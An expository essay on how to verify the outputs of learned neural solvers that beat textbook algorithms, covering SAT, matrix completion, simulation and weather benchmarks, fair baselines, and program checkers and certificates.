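# When learned models beat the textbook algorithm, how do we verify what they compute?

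## Learned solvers, textbook algorithms and what there is to verify

A learned solver is a trained neural network that takes an instance of a computational problem and returns an answer directly. The network is a long chain of additions, multiplications and simple nonlinear functions. Its behaviour depends on numbers called weights, often millions, which a training procedure adjusts until the outputs on example inputs are good. People usually can't tell from the weights what method the network follows. For most of the history of computing, people tackled such problems with methods that someone had written down and justified. Learned solvers now give better answers than those methods on some problems, but it is not obvious how to tell whether those answers are right.

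A problem instance is one input, such as a list of numbers to sort or a logical formula to satisfy. A specification defines which outputs are correct for each input, but not how to compute them. For sorting, the output must contain the same items as the input, each as many times as before, in non-decreasing order. An algorithm is a procedure for getting from the input to the output. The computer scientist Donald Knuth required that an algorithm end after finitely many steps, that each step be unambiguous, and that every operation be basic enough for a person to do with pencil and paper. An implementation is a program that carries out an algorithm on a machine.

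The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* arranges these as layers, each of which sets the standard of correctness for the layer below. One algorithm, such as mergesort, can have many implementations. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) points out that a sound proof of an algorithm's correctness is far from a guarantee that a program implementing it is correct, and collects cases of widely distributed software in which a correct algorithm was implemented incorrectly.

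We use "textbook algorithm" to mean a published, human-readable procedure with a known argument for why and when it works. Some of these arguments apply to far fewer cases than the methods' reputations suggest. A machine-found program is ordinary code that a learned system discovered. Anyone can read it and run it without that system, so a programmer can step through it line by line and apply any existing tool for checking code. A learned solver has no such code to read, because the network itself is the program.

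### Four problems and their textbook methods

Comparison sorting is the simplest case. The algorithm may only compare two items at a time and move them. Mergesort splits the list in half, sorts each half by the same method, and merges the halves by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two front items. We can prove by induction on length that it is correct on every input, because a list of one item is already in order, and merging two ordered lists yields an ordered list with nothing lost or added. Mergesort is also close to optimal in its number of comparisons. A list of $n$ distinct items can arrive in $n!$ orders, and $k$ yes-or-no comparisons can tell apart at most $2^k$ of them, so every method needs at least $\log_2(n!)$ comparisons in the worst case. Both this bound and mergesort's count grow like $n \log_2 n$. The remaining room for improvement is mostly in the time a real processor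 takes to sort short lists, and AlphaDev, a Google DeepMind system, found faster routines for this. Those routines are machine-found programs, whereas the other three cases involve learned solvers.

Low-rank matrix completion is the problem of filling in the missing entries of a table of numbers, such as the ratings that viewers would have given to films they never rated. Candès and Tao note in *The Power of Convex Relaxation* (2009) that this is hopeless in general when few entries are visible, but it can become possible when the table is known to have low rank. The rank is the number of independent rows, so in a rank-2 matrix every row is a weighted sum of the same two rows. Equivalently, it is the number of non-zero singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches space along a set of perpendicular directions. Finding the lowest-rank matrix that agrees with the visible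 entries is NP-hard, and every known algorithm that solves all instances takes time exponential in the dimensions. The textbook method instead minimises the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values. This is a convex problem, so standard optimisers reach the true minimum. Candès and Recht proved in *Exact Matrix Completion via Convex Optimization* (2008) that, for most low-rank matrices, the minimiser is exactly the hidden matrix with very high probability if enough entries are sampled.

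Recht (2009), in *A Simpler Approach to Matrix Completion*, brought the required number of entries down. In words, his theorem has three conditions: the visible positions are a uniformly random sample, the structure of the matrix is not concentrated in a few rows or columns, and the sample is large enough. Then, with high probability, the matrix of least nuclear norm is unique and equals the hidden one in every entry. "Large enough" means

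$$m \ge 32\,\beta\, c\, r\,(n_1+n_2)\,(\ln 2n_2)^2$$

visible entries for an $n_1 \times n_2$ matrix of rank $r$ (with $n_2$ the longer side), where $c$ measures the concentration and is never below 1, and a larger $\beta > 1$ buys a higher probability of success. It is worth putting numbers in. A 7-by-7 matrix of rank 2 would need more than 6,000 visible entries, and it has 49. For square matrices of rank 2 the bound does not drop below the total number of entries until the side reaches about 13,300. Below that size nuclear-norm minimisation may well work, but this theorem gives no reason to expect it to. The 7-by-7 case is the one on which Gopalani, Lubana and Hu (2024), in *Abrupt Learning in Transformers*, trained a network whose error is lower than that of nuclear-norm minimisation.

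Boolean satisfiability, or SAT, asks whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables makes a formula true. The formula is a list of clauses, all of which must hold, and each clause is an "or" of literals, which are variables or their negations. The standard complete method is conflict-driven search, described by Marques-Silva, Lynce and Malik (2008) in *Conflict-Driven Clause Learning SAT Solvers*. The program picks a variable and a value, then works out what that choice forces. If all but one of the literals in a clause are false, the last must be true. When a clause comes out false, the program traces the forced steps back to the choices that caused the conflict, adds a clause that rules out that combination, and backtracks. With the clauses "$a$ or $b$" and "$a$ or not $b$", for example, setting $a$ to false forces $b$ to be both true and false, so the program learns the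 clause "$a$" and never tries $a$ = false again. Every learned clause follows logically from the original ones, so the search loses no solutions. The method is sound and complete, meaning that it finds an assignment if one exists and correctly reports if none does, though this can take exponential time. Local search gives up completeness for speed. It starts from a full assignment and changes variables one at a time to reduce the number of violated clauses. If that number reaches zero, it has found a solution; if not, a solution may still exist. Neural solvers compete with both kinds of method but so far trail them on hard random instances, according to Skenderi, Buffoni and colleagues (2026) in *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks in Solving Hard Constraint Satisfaction Problems*.

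Physics simulation starts from equations that relate rates of change, and most of these equations have no formula for the solution. Numerical integration divides space into a grid and time into steps, and replaces derivatives with differences between neighbouring values. For heat in a rod, the new temperature at point $i$ is $u_i + \lambda(u_{i+1} - 2u_i + u_{i-1})$, where $\lambda$ depends on the material, the time step and the grid spacing. If $\lambda$ exceeds one half, small errors grow at every step until they overwhelm the solution. The central guarantee is the Lax equivalence theorem, which applies to linear equations whose solutions exist, are unique and depend continuously on the starting state. For these equations, a linear difference scheme that approaches the equation as the grid is made finer also approaches the true solution if and only if it is stable, meaning that errors do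 not grow without limit. The theorem does not bound the error of a single run on a given grid, and it does not cover the nonlinear equations of the atmosphere, which the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) integrates every day. On 25 February 2025 ECMWF (2025) put a learned forecasting model, AIFS, into operation beside its physics-based system. ECMWF's review of the year, *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* (2026), reports that AIFS has medium-range errors 5 to 15% lower than those of the physics-based system and beats it on most variables.

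### This answer, the error rate, or every input

People who ask whether a solver "works" may want to know any of three things. Here $f$ is the solver, and $S(x, y)$ means that $y$ is a correct output for input $x$, within some tolerance where answers are approximate.

- **This answer:** $S(x, f(x))$ holds for the one instance $x$ at hand.
- **The error rate:** for an instance drawn at random from a test distribution $D$, the probability that $S(x, f(x))$ fails is at most some small $\varepsilon$.
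- **Every input in a region:** $S(x, f(x))$ holds for all $x$ in a stated set $R$.

If a claim holds for every input in a region, it holds for each individual answer there. An error rate gives no such guarantee. If a solver errs once in 10,000 instances, a user holding one of its outputs still does not know whether that output is wrong. The errors may also cluster in a failure region, which an average over $D$ hides. Suppose the solver is wrong on all instances of some peculiar type that makes up 0.01% of the test distribution. The measured error rate can still be very low, but a user who works only with that type gets a wrong answer every time.

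A sorting program can't practically be tested on every input, since even ten 32-bit numbers can form $2^{320}$ different lists, about $10^{96}$. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can reveal bugs but can never establish that there are none. A textbook algorithm can instead be proved correct. Mergesort's proof by induction covers all $10^{96}$ lists at once, and therefore every individual answer and every test distribution, provided that the implementation is faithful. This is why knowing the procedure is so highly valued, but it is only a means to the correctly sorted list that the user wants.

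### Where the truth comes from

All three goals require a way to determine whether $S(x, y)$ holds, and the four problems differ most in this respect.

Sometimes the specification is a relation that anyone can check. Given a list and its supposed sorted version, a short program can confirm the order and count the items. Given a formula and an assignment, it can go through the clauses. Such a program is called a checker. It decides whether an output meets the specification, and it is simpler or faster than a solver. But when a solver answers that a formula has no satisfying assignment, it makes a claim about all $2^n$ assignments to $n$ variables, and the answer alone includes no evidence to check. This difficulty also affects the benchmark of Skenderi and colleagues, which counts an instance as satisfiable if at least one of the tested algorithms solved it. By that rule, 28,656 of the 42,000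 test instances with three variables per clause are satisfiable. The other 13,344 are either unsatisfiable or too hard for every solver tested, and the count does not distinguish between them.

In matrix completion, the correct answer is the full matrix that the visible entries came from. Gopalani and colleagues multiply a random 7-by-2 matrix by the transpose of another to get a rank-2 matrix, mask each entry with probability 0.3, and give the network the rest. They can score every entry of its output because they made the original matrix. In real applications, nobody has the full matrix. A film service can hold back some ratings and test on those, but it cannot check the predictions it wants to make, because users have not rated those films.

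For a simulated fluid or a heated rod, researchers get a reference solution by running a trusted integrator on a much finer grid with much smaller steps, and they treat the result as the truth. The reference is still an approximation, but its error is usually far smaller. It also takes a lot of computation, which a learned simulator is meant to avoid. Researchers can therefore compute references for a limited set of test instances, but it is impractical for users to compute one for each answer.

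Forecasters can check a weather forecast only against later observations, which arrive after people have had to act on it. The record of past forecasts still gives an error rate, which holds for new forecasts as long as the future resembles the past. A physics-based forecast starts from an "analysis", an estimate of the current state of the whole atmosphere. ECMWF computes this estimate by combining measurements with a short-range forecast, according to *From observations to forecasts* (2026). Most learned weather models depend on such products for both their training and their starting state, according to *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025). Scoring a forecast against an analysis, rather than against thermometer readings, therefore means comparing it with data that the physics-based model helped to produce.

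### The sceptical argument

There is a three-premise argument that none of this can justify using the learned solver in the cases where people most want to use it.

1. A result deserves trust only if someone knows that the procedure behind it is correct, or if it agrees with the result of a procedure that someone knows to be correct.
2. Nobody knows what procedure a trained network follows.
3. Where the network is better than the textbook method, a disagreement between the two is no evidence that the network erred.

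Suppose the network and the textbook algorithm return different answers to the same instance. A user can't justify trusting the network's answer by its procedure, which nobody knows, or by its agreement with the algorithm. A cautious user might discard the network's answer whenever the two disagree, but if the network is better, this throws away the answers that made it worth running. The sceptic concludes that a learned solver's results are trustworthy only where they add nothing to the textbook method's.

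Ordinary practice supports the demand for a known procedure. McConnell and colleagues describe program testing as running a program on inputs whose correct output is already known by other means, for example from another program believed to be correct. In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán (2026) states a philosophical version of the demand, which he then opposes: a person is justified in believing an output if the path by which the algorithm reached it has been shown, and the person has reasons to think the algorithm really took that path. A good score alone can mislead. Durán's example is a network that Wu and Zhang trained in 2016 to sort about 1,850 identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals. It scored 0.954 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups, and Wu and Zhang announced a "law of normality" for the faces of non-criminals. Durán denies that predictive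 accuracy of this kind is a standard for truth or scientific value.

Applied strictly, however, the same demand disqualifies nuclear-norm minimisation on a 7-by-7 matrix, where Recht's theorem guarantees nothing, and the integration of the nonlinear weather equations, which the Lax theorem does not cover. In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) state the sceptical challenge for computer simulations generally, most of which run through far more steps than any human can survey, and reject its conclusion. Durán instead defends reliabilism, the view that an output is justified if it comes from a system that is right most of the time. The evidence for that can come from outside the algorithm, from formal methods, performance metrics, expert competence and research practice. A sceptic can reply that such a system is still sometimes wrong, and that the question was whether this particular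 answer is right. The word "only" in the premise can also be questioned, because a person can check a sorted list against the specification regardless of what sorted it. This works where a correct answer is defined by a relation anyone can check, but it is much less clear what the equivalent would be for an unwritten film rating or next week's rain.

In the literal sense, we do know the network's procedure. Every weight is on disk, an engineer can log every multiplication, and the whole computation meets Knuth's conditions for an algorithm. But we lack an argument that these steps meet the specification. Durán and Formanek start from Paul Humphreys' definition, under which a process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". They take those elements to be the steps of a justification, which a person may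 have no access to or be unable to survey in full. In this sense, it is plausible that nobody knows the procedure of most networks today. But the definition is relative to a person and a time, so this could change for a particular network as soon as somebody works out its method. For a permanent conclusion, the sceptic needs Humphreys' stronger notion of essential opacity, under which human limits make the knowledge impossible.

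The premise about disagreement is too strong. Suppose the network errs on 1% of instances and the textbook method on 5%, independently, and that they never make the same mistake. They then disagree on about 6% of instances, and the network is wrong on about 17% of those. Disagreement is therefore substantial evidence against the network, because it raises the probability of a network error from 1% to 17%, but the textbook method is still five times as likely to be wrong. The sceptic can accept this weaker version of the premise.

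The premise also applies only where the network is better, and that condition often fails. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (2024) found that, of 76 articles claiming that a learned solver outperformed a standard numerical method on fluid-related equations, 60 had used a weak baseline. If the textbook method is actually better, disagreement with it is a good reason to suspect the network.

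Anyone who has found that a network beats the textbook method must have checked both against something else, such as hidden matrices, finer grids or last year's weather. Comparing them only with each other would show that they differ, but not which is closer to the truth. So a sceptic who grants that the network is better has already granted that we can check accuracy without relying on the textbook method, though perhaps only on average. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, give chess as the standard example. Anyone can establish that an engine is stronger than every human by letting it play and counting the wins, but no human player is in a position to correct its choice of a particular move.

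## What it takes to show that a learned model is better

Unlike a match between chess engines, a comparison of solvers has no set rules for the starting point, the time limit or what counts as a win. The people who run the comparison choose these conditions themselves, and often they also built one of the solvers.

Anyone who claims that a learned solver beats a textbook algorithm needs to state which instances both methods attempted and how large they were, which textbook method served as the baseline and whether anyone tuned it, and how much time each method got and on what hardware. If the methods give approximate answers, a fair comparison also measures their speed at equal accuracy. In the difference scheme for heat in a rod, for example, halving the grid spacing doubles the number of points, and keeping $\lambda$ below one half then requires time steps a quarter as long, so the fine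 run takes eight times as long as the coarse one. A network that is only as accurate as the coarse run should therefore be compared with the coarse run's speed.

### Neural SAT solvers on random formulas

Random formulas are a convenient test because researchers can generate as many as they like and control how hard they are. In random K-SAT, a generator picks K variables at random for each clause and negates each with probability one half. Difficulty depends mainly on the density $\alpha$, the number of clauses per variable. Large random 3-SAT formulas almost always have a solution if $\alpha$ is below 4.267 and almost never if it is above; for 4-SAT the threshold is 9.931. Even below the threshold, a solution can be hard to find. *Fast Almost-Uniform Sampling of Random k-SAT Solutions* (2026) points out that the proof of the threshold does not give a polynomial-time algorithm for finding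 solutions at all densities below it.

Skenderi and colleagues generated formulas with densities from 3 to 5 for 3-SAT and from 8 to 10 for 4-SAT. They also generated random graphs to colour with three or five colours so that no two neighbouring nodes match. They trained the networks on instances with 16 to 256 variables. The test instances have up to 16,384 variables, but they scored the networks only on those with up to 1,024 and ran only the two best classical methods on the largest instances.

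Both SAT networks in the benchmark treat a formula as a graph, with a node for each literal and each clause, and an edge between each literal and the clauses it occurs in. In NeuroSAT, the earliest network of this kind, every node has a vector. In each iteration, the literals pass information to their clauses, the clauses pass information back, and small trained networks update the vectors. After the last iteration, another small network turns each literal's vector into a vote for true or false.

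QuerySAT adds feedback by proposing a value between 0 and 1 for each variable at every step and computing how far the proposal is from satisfying the formula. If the values are treated as independent probabilities of being true, the clause "$a$ or not $b$" holds with probability $1-(1-a)b$. QuerySAT sums the negative logarithms of these probabilities over all clauses, and uses the sum and its gradient in the next step. The sum is zero only when every clause is certain to hold. Skenderi and colleagues trained both QuerySAT and NeuroSAT to minimise this sum. NeuroSAT did much worse when they instead trained it to reproduce solutions from a conventional solver.

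The strongest classical method was focused Metropolis search, a form of local search. It picks a random violated clause, then a random variable in that clause. It flips the variable if doing so would not increase the number of violated clauses, and otherwise flips it with probability $\eta^\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the increase. With the 3-SAT setting of $\eta = 0.37$, it accepts a flip that adds two violated clauses about 14% of the time, which helps the search escape dead ends. Simulated annealing, another baseline, tries variables from anywhere in the formula and becomes less likely to accept harmful flips as the run proceeds.

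The time budget needed care, because a fixed number of iterations handicaps every method on large instances. Each method therefore got a number of steps proportional to the number of variables $N$: $2N$ iterations for the networks, $100N$ rounds for focused search and $1{,}000N$ for annealing, where a round is $N$ attempted flips. These are the percentages of satisfiable formulas that each method solved:

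| Method | 3-SAT, up to 256 variables | 3-SAT, 512 and 1,024 | 4-SAT, up to 256 variables | 4-SAT, 512 and 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroSAT | 84.5 | 71.1 | 47.5 | 15.3 |
| QuerySAT | 92.4 | 89.6 | 66.6 | 60.0 |
| Simulated annealing | 98.8 | 95.3 | 82.6 | 81.3 |
| Focused Metropolis search | 99.98 | 99.8 | 95.2 | 98.6 |

The benchmark counts only formulas that some method solved, mostly in long runs of focused search, so the true percentages may be lower. The ranking within a column would stay the same, because all the methods share the same denominator. Lack of time doesn't explain why the networks lost. On 3-SAT formulas with 1,024 variables and a density of 4.1, NeuroSAT took 14.6 seconds on average and QuerySAT took 134, compared with 1.8 for focused search. The networks would probably run faster on a graphics processor (GPU) than on the processor in this test, but they would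 not solve more formulas in $2N$ iterations.

A percentage like this also depends on the mix of densities in the test set, since including more low-density formulas would raise every method's score. Skenderi and colleagues therefore estimated an algorithmic threshold for each method, the density below which it solves almost all very large random formulas. They plotted the probability of success against density for several sizes. The curves get steeper as $N$ grows, and the point where they cross estimates the threshold. For 3-SAT the estimates are 3.8 for NeuroSAT, 4.1 for QuerySAT and annealing, and 4.2 for focused search. For 4-SAT the estimates are much further apart: at most about 8.1 for NeuroSAT, 9.1 for QuerySAT, 9.5 for annealing and 9.8 for focused search. A researcher who tested only 3-SAT, as much earlier work did, could easily conclude that QuerySAT was nearly as good as focused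 search. The networks' figures are extrapolated from fairly small formulas, so they are reliable to two digits at most.

The colouring results show how much the choice of baseline and graph size matters. On three-colour instances with up to 256 nodes, a graph network that fits new weights to every graph solved 92.5% of the colourable ones, and simulated annealing solved 90.3%. On graphs with 512 and 1,024 nodes, the network solved 69.9% and annealing 72.8%. Focused search solved more than 99% at both of these larger sizes, and on one set of 1,024-node graphs it took 0.006 seconds on average, compared with 61 seconds for the network. A paper that compared the network only with annealing, and only on the smaller graphs, could truthfully report that a neural method beats a classical one.

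Wu (2025), in *Unrealized Expectations*, compared methods for finding the largest set of nodes in a graph with no two joined by an edge. On graphs from the training distribution, the classical solver KaMIS, running on a single processor, consistently beat the leading learned methods, some of which often failed to beat a simple greedy rule. The classical advantage is therefore not limited to instances larger than those the networks trained on. Better training might close the gap, since NeuroSAT and QuerySAT are several years old, but Mojžíšek, Hůla and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Approaches to SAT Solving*, improved the training of NeuroSAT-type networks considerably and still described such networks as uncompetitive with the best SAT solvers. These results concern networks that output an assignment themselves, not machine-found programs such as the solvers from SATLUTION, a system that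 rewrites solver code.

### What a graph network can tell apart

Training cannot fix some of the networks' failures. In *On the Expressive Power of GNNs for Boolean Satisfiability*, Peltonen and Wattenhofer (2026) analysed which formulas a graph network could distinguish with ideal weights. They used the Weisfeiler-Leman test, which gives all literals one colour and all clauses another, then repeatedly recolours each node according to its own colour and its neighbours' colours. If two nodes never receive different colours, a standard graph network must give them the same output.

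A formula with three variables is enough to make such a network fail. Suppose the clauses require $x_1 = x_3$, $x_1 \ne x_2$ and $x_2 \ne x_3$. Setting $x_1$ and $x_3$ to true and $x_2$ to false satisfies them. Changing the last requirement to $x_2 = x_3$ makes the formula unsatisfiable. In both versions every literal occurs in exactly two clauses and every clause contains two literals, so the recolouring never separates any literal from any other, and the network has to give the same answer for both formulas. It can't even output a solution to the satisfiable one, because it must treat $x_1$ and $x_2$ alike and they need different values. More powerful versions of the test colour groups of nodes together, but Peltonen and Wattenhofer proved that every level of the test fails to distinguish some satisfiable 3-SAT formula from some unsatisfiable one.

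To measure how often this matters in practice, they then took satisfiable formulas, required literals of the same colour to take the same value, and checked whether a solution remained. Random 3-SAT formulas almost always passed after three rounds of recolouring. Only 234 of 448 satisfiable formulas from the International SAT Competition passed. These formulas come from applications such as cryptography and hardware checking, or are deliberately constructed to be hard. A network can find a solution only if the formula passes, and even then it may not. A network could therefore do best on every random benchmark and still be unable, whatever its weights, to solve nearly half of these competition formulas.

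This limit probably does not explain the poor scores on random formulas, whose literals are easy to tell apart. *A Geometric Perspective on the Difficulties of Learning GNN-based SAT Solvers* (2025) attributes those scores instead to a few bottlenecks in the graph, where information from many distant nodes has to pass through fixed-size vectors that can't hold all of it. Rewiring the test graphs to reduce these bottlenecks made the problems much easier to solve.

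### Speed claims for learned simulators

Learned simulators have a better reputation than neural SAT solvers, and much of that reputation is for speed. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, Nick McGreivy and Ammar Hakim tried to find every article up to April 2023 that used machine learning to solve a fluid-related equation and compared its speed with a standard numerical method. They searched the publication lists of researchers in the field and the citations of two central papers. They excluded weather models, and also physics-informed neural networks, a popular approach that fits a network to the equation itself, because numerical methods were already known to be faster than those networks. Of the 82 articles they found, 76 reported that the learned solver did better, four reported that it did worse, and two reported mixed results.

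The reviewers applied two rules to the 76 wins. The comparison had to be at equal accuracy or equal running time, and the numerical method had to be an efficient one for that equation. Where they were unsure, they let the article pass. Sixty articles broke at least one rule, two were doubtful, and 14 passed. Those that passed tended to report smaller improvements. These are the judgements of two people who work on numerical methods, but they also emailed every article's authors. They received 15 responses, seven agreeing and six disagreeing, and revised six of the 76 entries as a result.

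McGreivy and Hakim also re-ran ten of the comparisons against stronger baselines, and the standard method won seven. One learned solver for the Poisson equation went from two or three times faster than its baseline to about a thousand times slower. The best known of the learned models that still won is the Fourier neural operator (FNO), a network that maps the starting state of a fluid to a later state. Its developers reported 0.005 seconds per solution against 2.2 seconds for a numerical solver, but the numerical solution was far more accurate. Against a different scheme on a 7-by-7 grid, the network's speed advantage shrank from roughly a thousandfold to sevenfold, with the network running on a GPU and the scheme on a laptop. The ten cases are not a random sample, because McGreivy and Hakim mostly chose highly cited articles about one- and two-dimensional problems with simple shapes, where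 efficient classical methods are arguably easiest to apply.

Negative results seem to be missing from the literature too. Of 232 abstracts that reported experimental results, 220 mentioned only positive ones and none mentioned only negative ones. A reader who averages published claims will therefore overestimate learned solvers even if every comparison is fair.

Brandstetter, who had co-developed one of the seven solvers that lost, published a response in *Envisioning better benchmarks for machine learning PDE solvers* (2024). Brandstetter still considers the approach promising, but accepts that fair comparison has been a problem and calls for harder benchmark problems. Some developers have since adopted the equal-accuracy rule. *Generalized Neural Operator for Parametric and Boundary-Value Problems* (2026) describes coarsening the numerical solver until its accuracy matched the network's.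 The network was then about twice as fast on the heat equation and four times as fast on advection.

The review covered only fluids, so it left open whether other fields had the same problem. Yang and Wang (2026), in *How the Classical Baseline Shapes Machine-Learning Speed Claims in Topology Optimization*, tested eight learned methods for deciding where to place material in a structure. One of them, Optimize Any Topology, generates a design directly, and its published timings imply that it is 134 times as fast as the classical method. When Yang and Wang ran both released programs on one workstation, the factor was 79. It fell to 19 when they replaced the classical program with an efficient implementation of the same algorithm. When they timed that implementation only until its design was as good as the network's, the factor fell to 3.5, or 1.7 under a looser matching rule. They chose the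 stopping point after seeing the runs, so a real user would not quite get the classical method's best time. A second learned method was slower than classical code in all six problems at matched quality. Of the other six methods, two kept their advantage, one saw it shrink, one lost it, and two could not be compared. A weak baseline is therefore a reason to repeat the measurement, since the learned method may keep its advantage.

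Even a fair time per answer leaves out the cost of making the network. Let $C_{\text{data}}$ and $C_{\text{train}}$ be the costs of generating training data and of training, and let $t_c$ and $t_n$ be the times that the classical solver and the network need per answer at equal accuracy. The network starts to save time only after

$$N^* = \frac{C_{\text{data}} + C_{\text{train}}}{t_c - t_n}$$

queries. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations*, applied this to the showcase application from the original FNO paper. Data generation and training took about 12 hours, and the reported times save 2.195 seconds per query, so the break-even point is about 20,000 queries. The application needed 30,000, which took about 12 hours with the network and 18 without it. A 440-fold speed-up per query became a 1.5-fold speed-up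 overall. And the 2.2 seconds came from a more accurate solver. If the fair advantage in that application were also only sevenfold, each query would save about 0.03 seconds, and recovering the 12 hours would take some 1.4 million queries.

Huang and colleagues also measured the break-even point directly for flow through a porous material, comparing an FNO on a GPU with a good classical solver on one processor core. No network with an error below 1% broke even before about 31,000 queries. Finer grids put the network at a greater disadvantage because they increased the computation it needed, while its error still depended mostly on the amount of training data. A coarse classical run could therefore still match its accuracy.

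### Average wins and the instances a user has

Suppose a fair benchmark contains 1,000 satisfiable formulas, 900 of them random and 100 from circuit design. The network solves 95% of the random formulas and 20% of the circuit formulas, 875 in total. The textbook method solves 85% of the random formulas and 90% of the circuit formulas, 855 in total. The network wins by two percentage points, but a circuit engineer who switches to it goes from solving 90% of formulas to solving 20%. The overall winner also depends on the mix. With 850 random formulas and 150 from circuits, the textbook method would win by two points. Since the engineer knows where each formula came from, the sensible policy is to use the better solver for each kind, which solves 945 of the original 1,000. Finding this policy requires separate results for each kind of formula, not just the two averages.

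Which model does better can depend on the benchmark. Huang and colleagues compared published results for FNO and U-Net, another common type of network, across three collections of test problems. FNO did better on every task in the first collection, on 43% of tasks in the second and on 20% in the third. Classical solvers can also struggle on different problems. *Hard Instances on Demand* (2026) describes a search program that evolved small formulas that three SAT solvers were all slow to solve. A fourth solver, march, solved the two hardest in 0.63 and 0.42 seconds. When the search also targeted march, it found formulas that were hard for all four.

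A user whose instances all belong to a group on which the network wins need not worry about this. The network that beats nuclear-norm minimisation on 7-by-7 matrices is still useful to somebody with 7-by-7 matrices, even though it might fail on larger ones. Huang and colleagues consider learned solvers easiest to justify when the training data already exist or many projects share them, because then no single user has to save enough work to make up for producing the data. A laboratory that solves the same equation a million times with slightly different coefficients can gain a lot from a modest advantage.

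I think this reply is right, but the claim that the learned model is better then depends on the user's instances staying in the favourable group, which somebody has to check.

To make the comparison fairer, the baseline should also be a classical method specialised for the same narrow task as the network. McGreivy and Hakim warn that general-purpose numerical software gives up speed to handle many equations, whereas a network usually trains on just one. *Numerical PDE solvers outperform neural PDE solvers* (2025) describes a specialised baseline, a finite-difference scheme that learns the equation's unknown coefficients from the same kind of data as the network. Its errors were about a tenth of FNO's, though extending it to a broader class of equations means changing the program.

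## Checking an answer without knowing how it was found

A user who can check each answer does not need to know which solver is better on average. If a network's assignment satisfies the formula at hand, the user can accept it regardless of how the network found it or scored on a benchmark. The sceptical argument rests on the assumption that we can trust a result only if it comes from a known procedure, but a good check lets us trust it without one. How far this goes depends on how much work the check takes and exactly what it establishes, and both vary greatly between problems.

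### Checkers and certificates

In the late 1980s the computer scientist Manuel Blum proposed checking programs one answer at a time, and then developed the theory with Sampath Kannan. Kompella and Adleman (1991), in *Fast Checkers for Cryptography*, give Blum's definition in full. Write $\pi(I)$ for the correct output on instance $I$ of a problem $\pi$. A checker $C$ receives a program $P$, an instance $I$ and a number $k$ that sets the desired confidence. It can use random numbers, and it can run $P$ on other inputs. For every program $P$ that always halts, two conditions must hold:

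- If $P$ is correct on all instances, $C$ outputs "correct" with probability at least $1 - 2^{-k}$.
- If $P(I) \neq \pi(I)$, $C$ outputs "buggy" with probability at least $1 - 2^{-k}$.

If $P$ is right on $I$ but wrong somewhere else, either output is allowed, so "buggy" does not necessarily mean that this answer is wrong. With $k = 40$, a wrong answer passes less than once in a trillion checks. This probability comes only from the checker's random numbers. The definition makes no assumption about where the instance came from, and "every program" includes a trained network or a program written to deceive the checker.

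The definition so far also allows a useless checker that runs a trusted program for the same problem and compares the results. Kompella and Adleman therefore require the checker's own running time, not counting its calls to $P$, to grow more slowly than that of any program that solves the problem. Their checker for $a^b \bmod m$, the central operation in RSA encryption, needs on the order of $\log \log b$ multiplications when $m$ is about the same size as $b$, while the best known method of computing the answer needs about $\log b$. The checker runs $P$ on random related exponents, an idea also used in self-correction.

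On input $x$, a certifying algorithm outputs an answer $y$ and a certificate $w$, which is extra data that makes the answer easier to check. The checker looks at all three. Suppose we ask whether the nodes of a graph can be coloured red and blue so that every edge joins two different colours. For "yes", the certificate is the colouring. For "no", it is a cycle with an odd number of edges, because two colours can't alternate all the way around such a cycle. The user only has to confirm that the graph contains this cycle, and doesn't need to know why every graph without a two-colouring contains an odd cycle, which is the harder half of the theorem. McConnell and colleagues require that the check be trivial to carry out, and that there be a simple proof that an accepted certificate makes the answer correct. Blum and Kannan's checkers only have to run in polynomial time, so they can be complicated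 programs with bugs of their own.

McConnell and colleagues came to this view partly through a mistake in LEDA, Mehlhorn and Näher's widely used library of algorithms. Its test for whether a graph can be drawn in the plane without crossing edges followed a well-known correct algorithm, but it rejected some graphs that can be drawn this way. Users believed the answer partly because they knew the algorithm was correct. The repaired version returns either a description of a drawing or a part of the graph that makes a drawing impossible. At first this made the running time quadratic instead of linear, and finding a linear-time certifying version took some time. For some other problems, nobody has found a certifying algorithm as fast as the ordinary one.

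A useful certificate for a learned solver's answer has to come from the structure of the problem. In theory every algorithm has a certificate, because a program can return its own code with a formal proof that the code is correct, but nobody has such a proof for a learned network.

### Sorted lists, matrix products and linear programs

When a network sorts a list, one pass through the output confirms the order, but checking that the output has the same items as the input is harder. If the input is 3, 1, 3 and the network returns 1, 1, 3, the output is in order and every value in it occurs in the input, but a 1 has replaced one of the 3s. The obvious way to compare the items is to sort both lists, but then checking the answer takes as long as solving the problem.

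*Lecture 11*, from a course at the University of California, Davis, avoids this with random numbers. From the input $a_1, \dots, a_n$ and the output $b_1, \dots, b_n$, form the polynomials

$$P(x) = (x-a_1)\cdots(x-a_n), \qquad Q(x) = (x-b_1)\cdots(x-b_n).$$

The order of the factors doesn't matter, so $P$ and $Q$ are the same polynomial exactly when the two lists contain the same items the same number of times. The checker evaluates both polynomials at a random point. In the example, $P(5) = 2 \cdot 4 \cdot 2 = 16$ and $Q(5) = 4 \cdot 4 \cdot 2 = 32$, so it rejects. If the lists differ, $P - Q$ is a non-zero polynomial of degree at most $n-1$, because the $x^n$ terms cancel, so it is zero at no more than $n-1$ points. If the checker draws its point from $M$ possibilities, it therefore misses the error with probability at most $(n-1)/M$. For a million items, and arithmetic modulo a prime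 near $2^{61}$ that is larger than every item, this probability is less than one in two trillion.

A certificate makes the random numbers unnecessary. *Program Correctness through Self-Certification* describes a sorting program that also outputs a certificate listing the input position each output item came from. For each output item, the checker confirms that the listed position holds that item, then marks the position as used. In the example, only the second input position holds a 1, so the certificate would have to list that position twice, and the checker would find it already marked. The check takes a single pass, and the checker is short enough to verify formally.

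Another option is to restrict what the solver can do. McConnell and colleagues note that a sorting program that only swaps items cannot lose or duplicate one, so only the order needs checking. The same is true when a network chooses the swaps and ordinary code carries them out. If the network writes out the sorted numbers itself, the check must also confirm that none were lost or duplicated.

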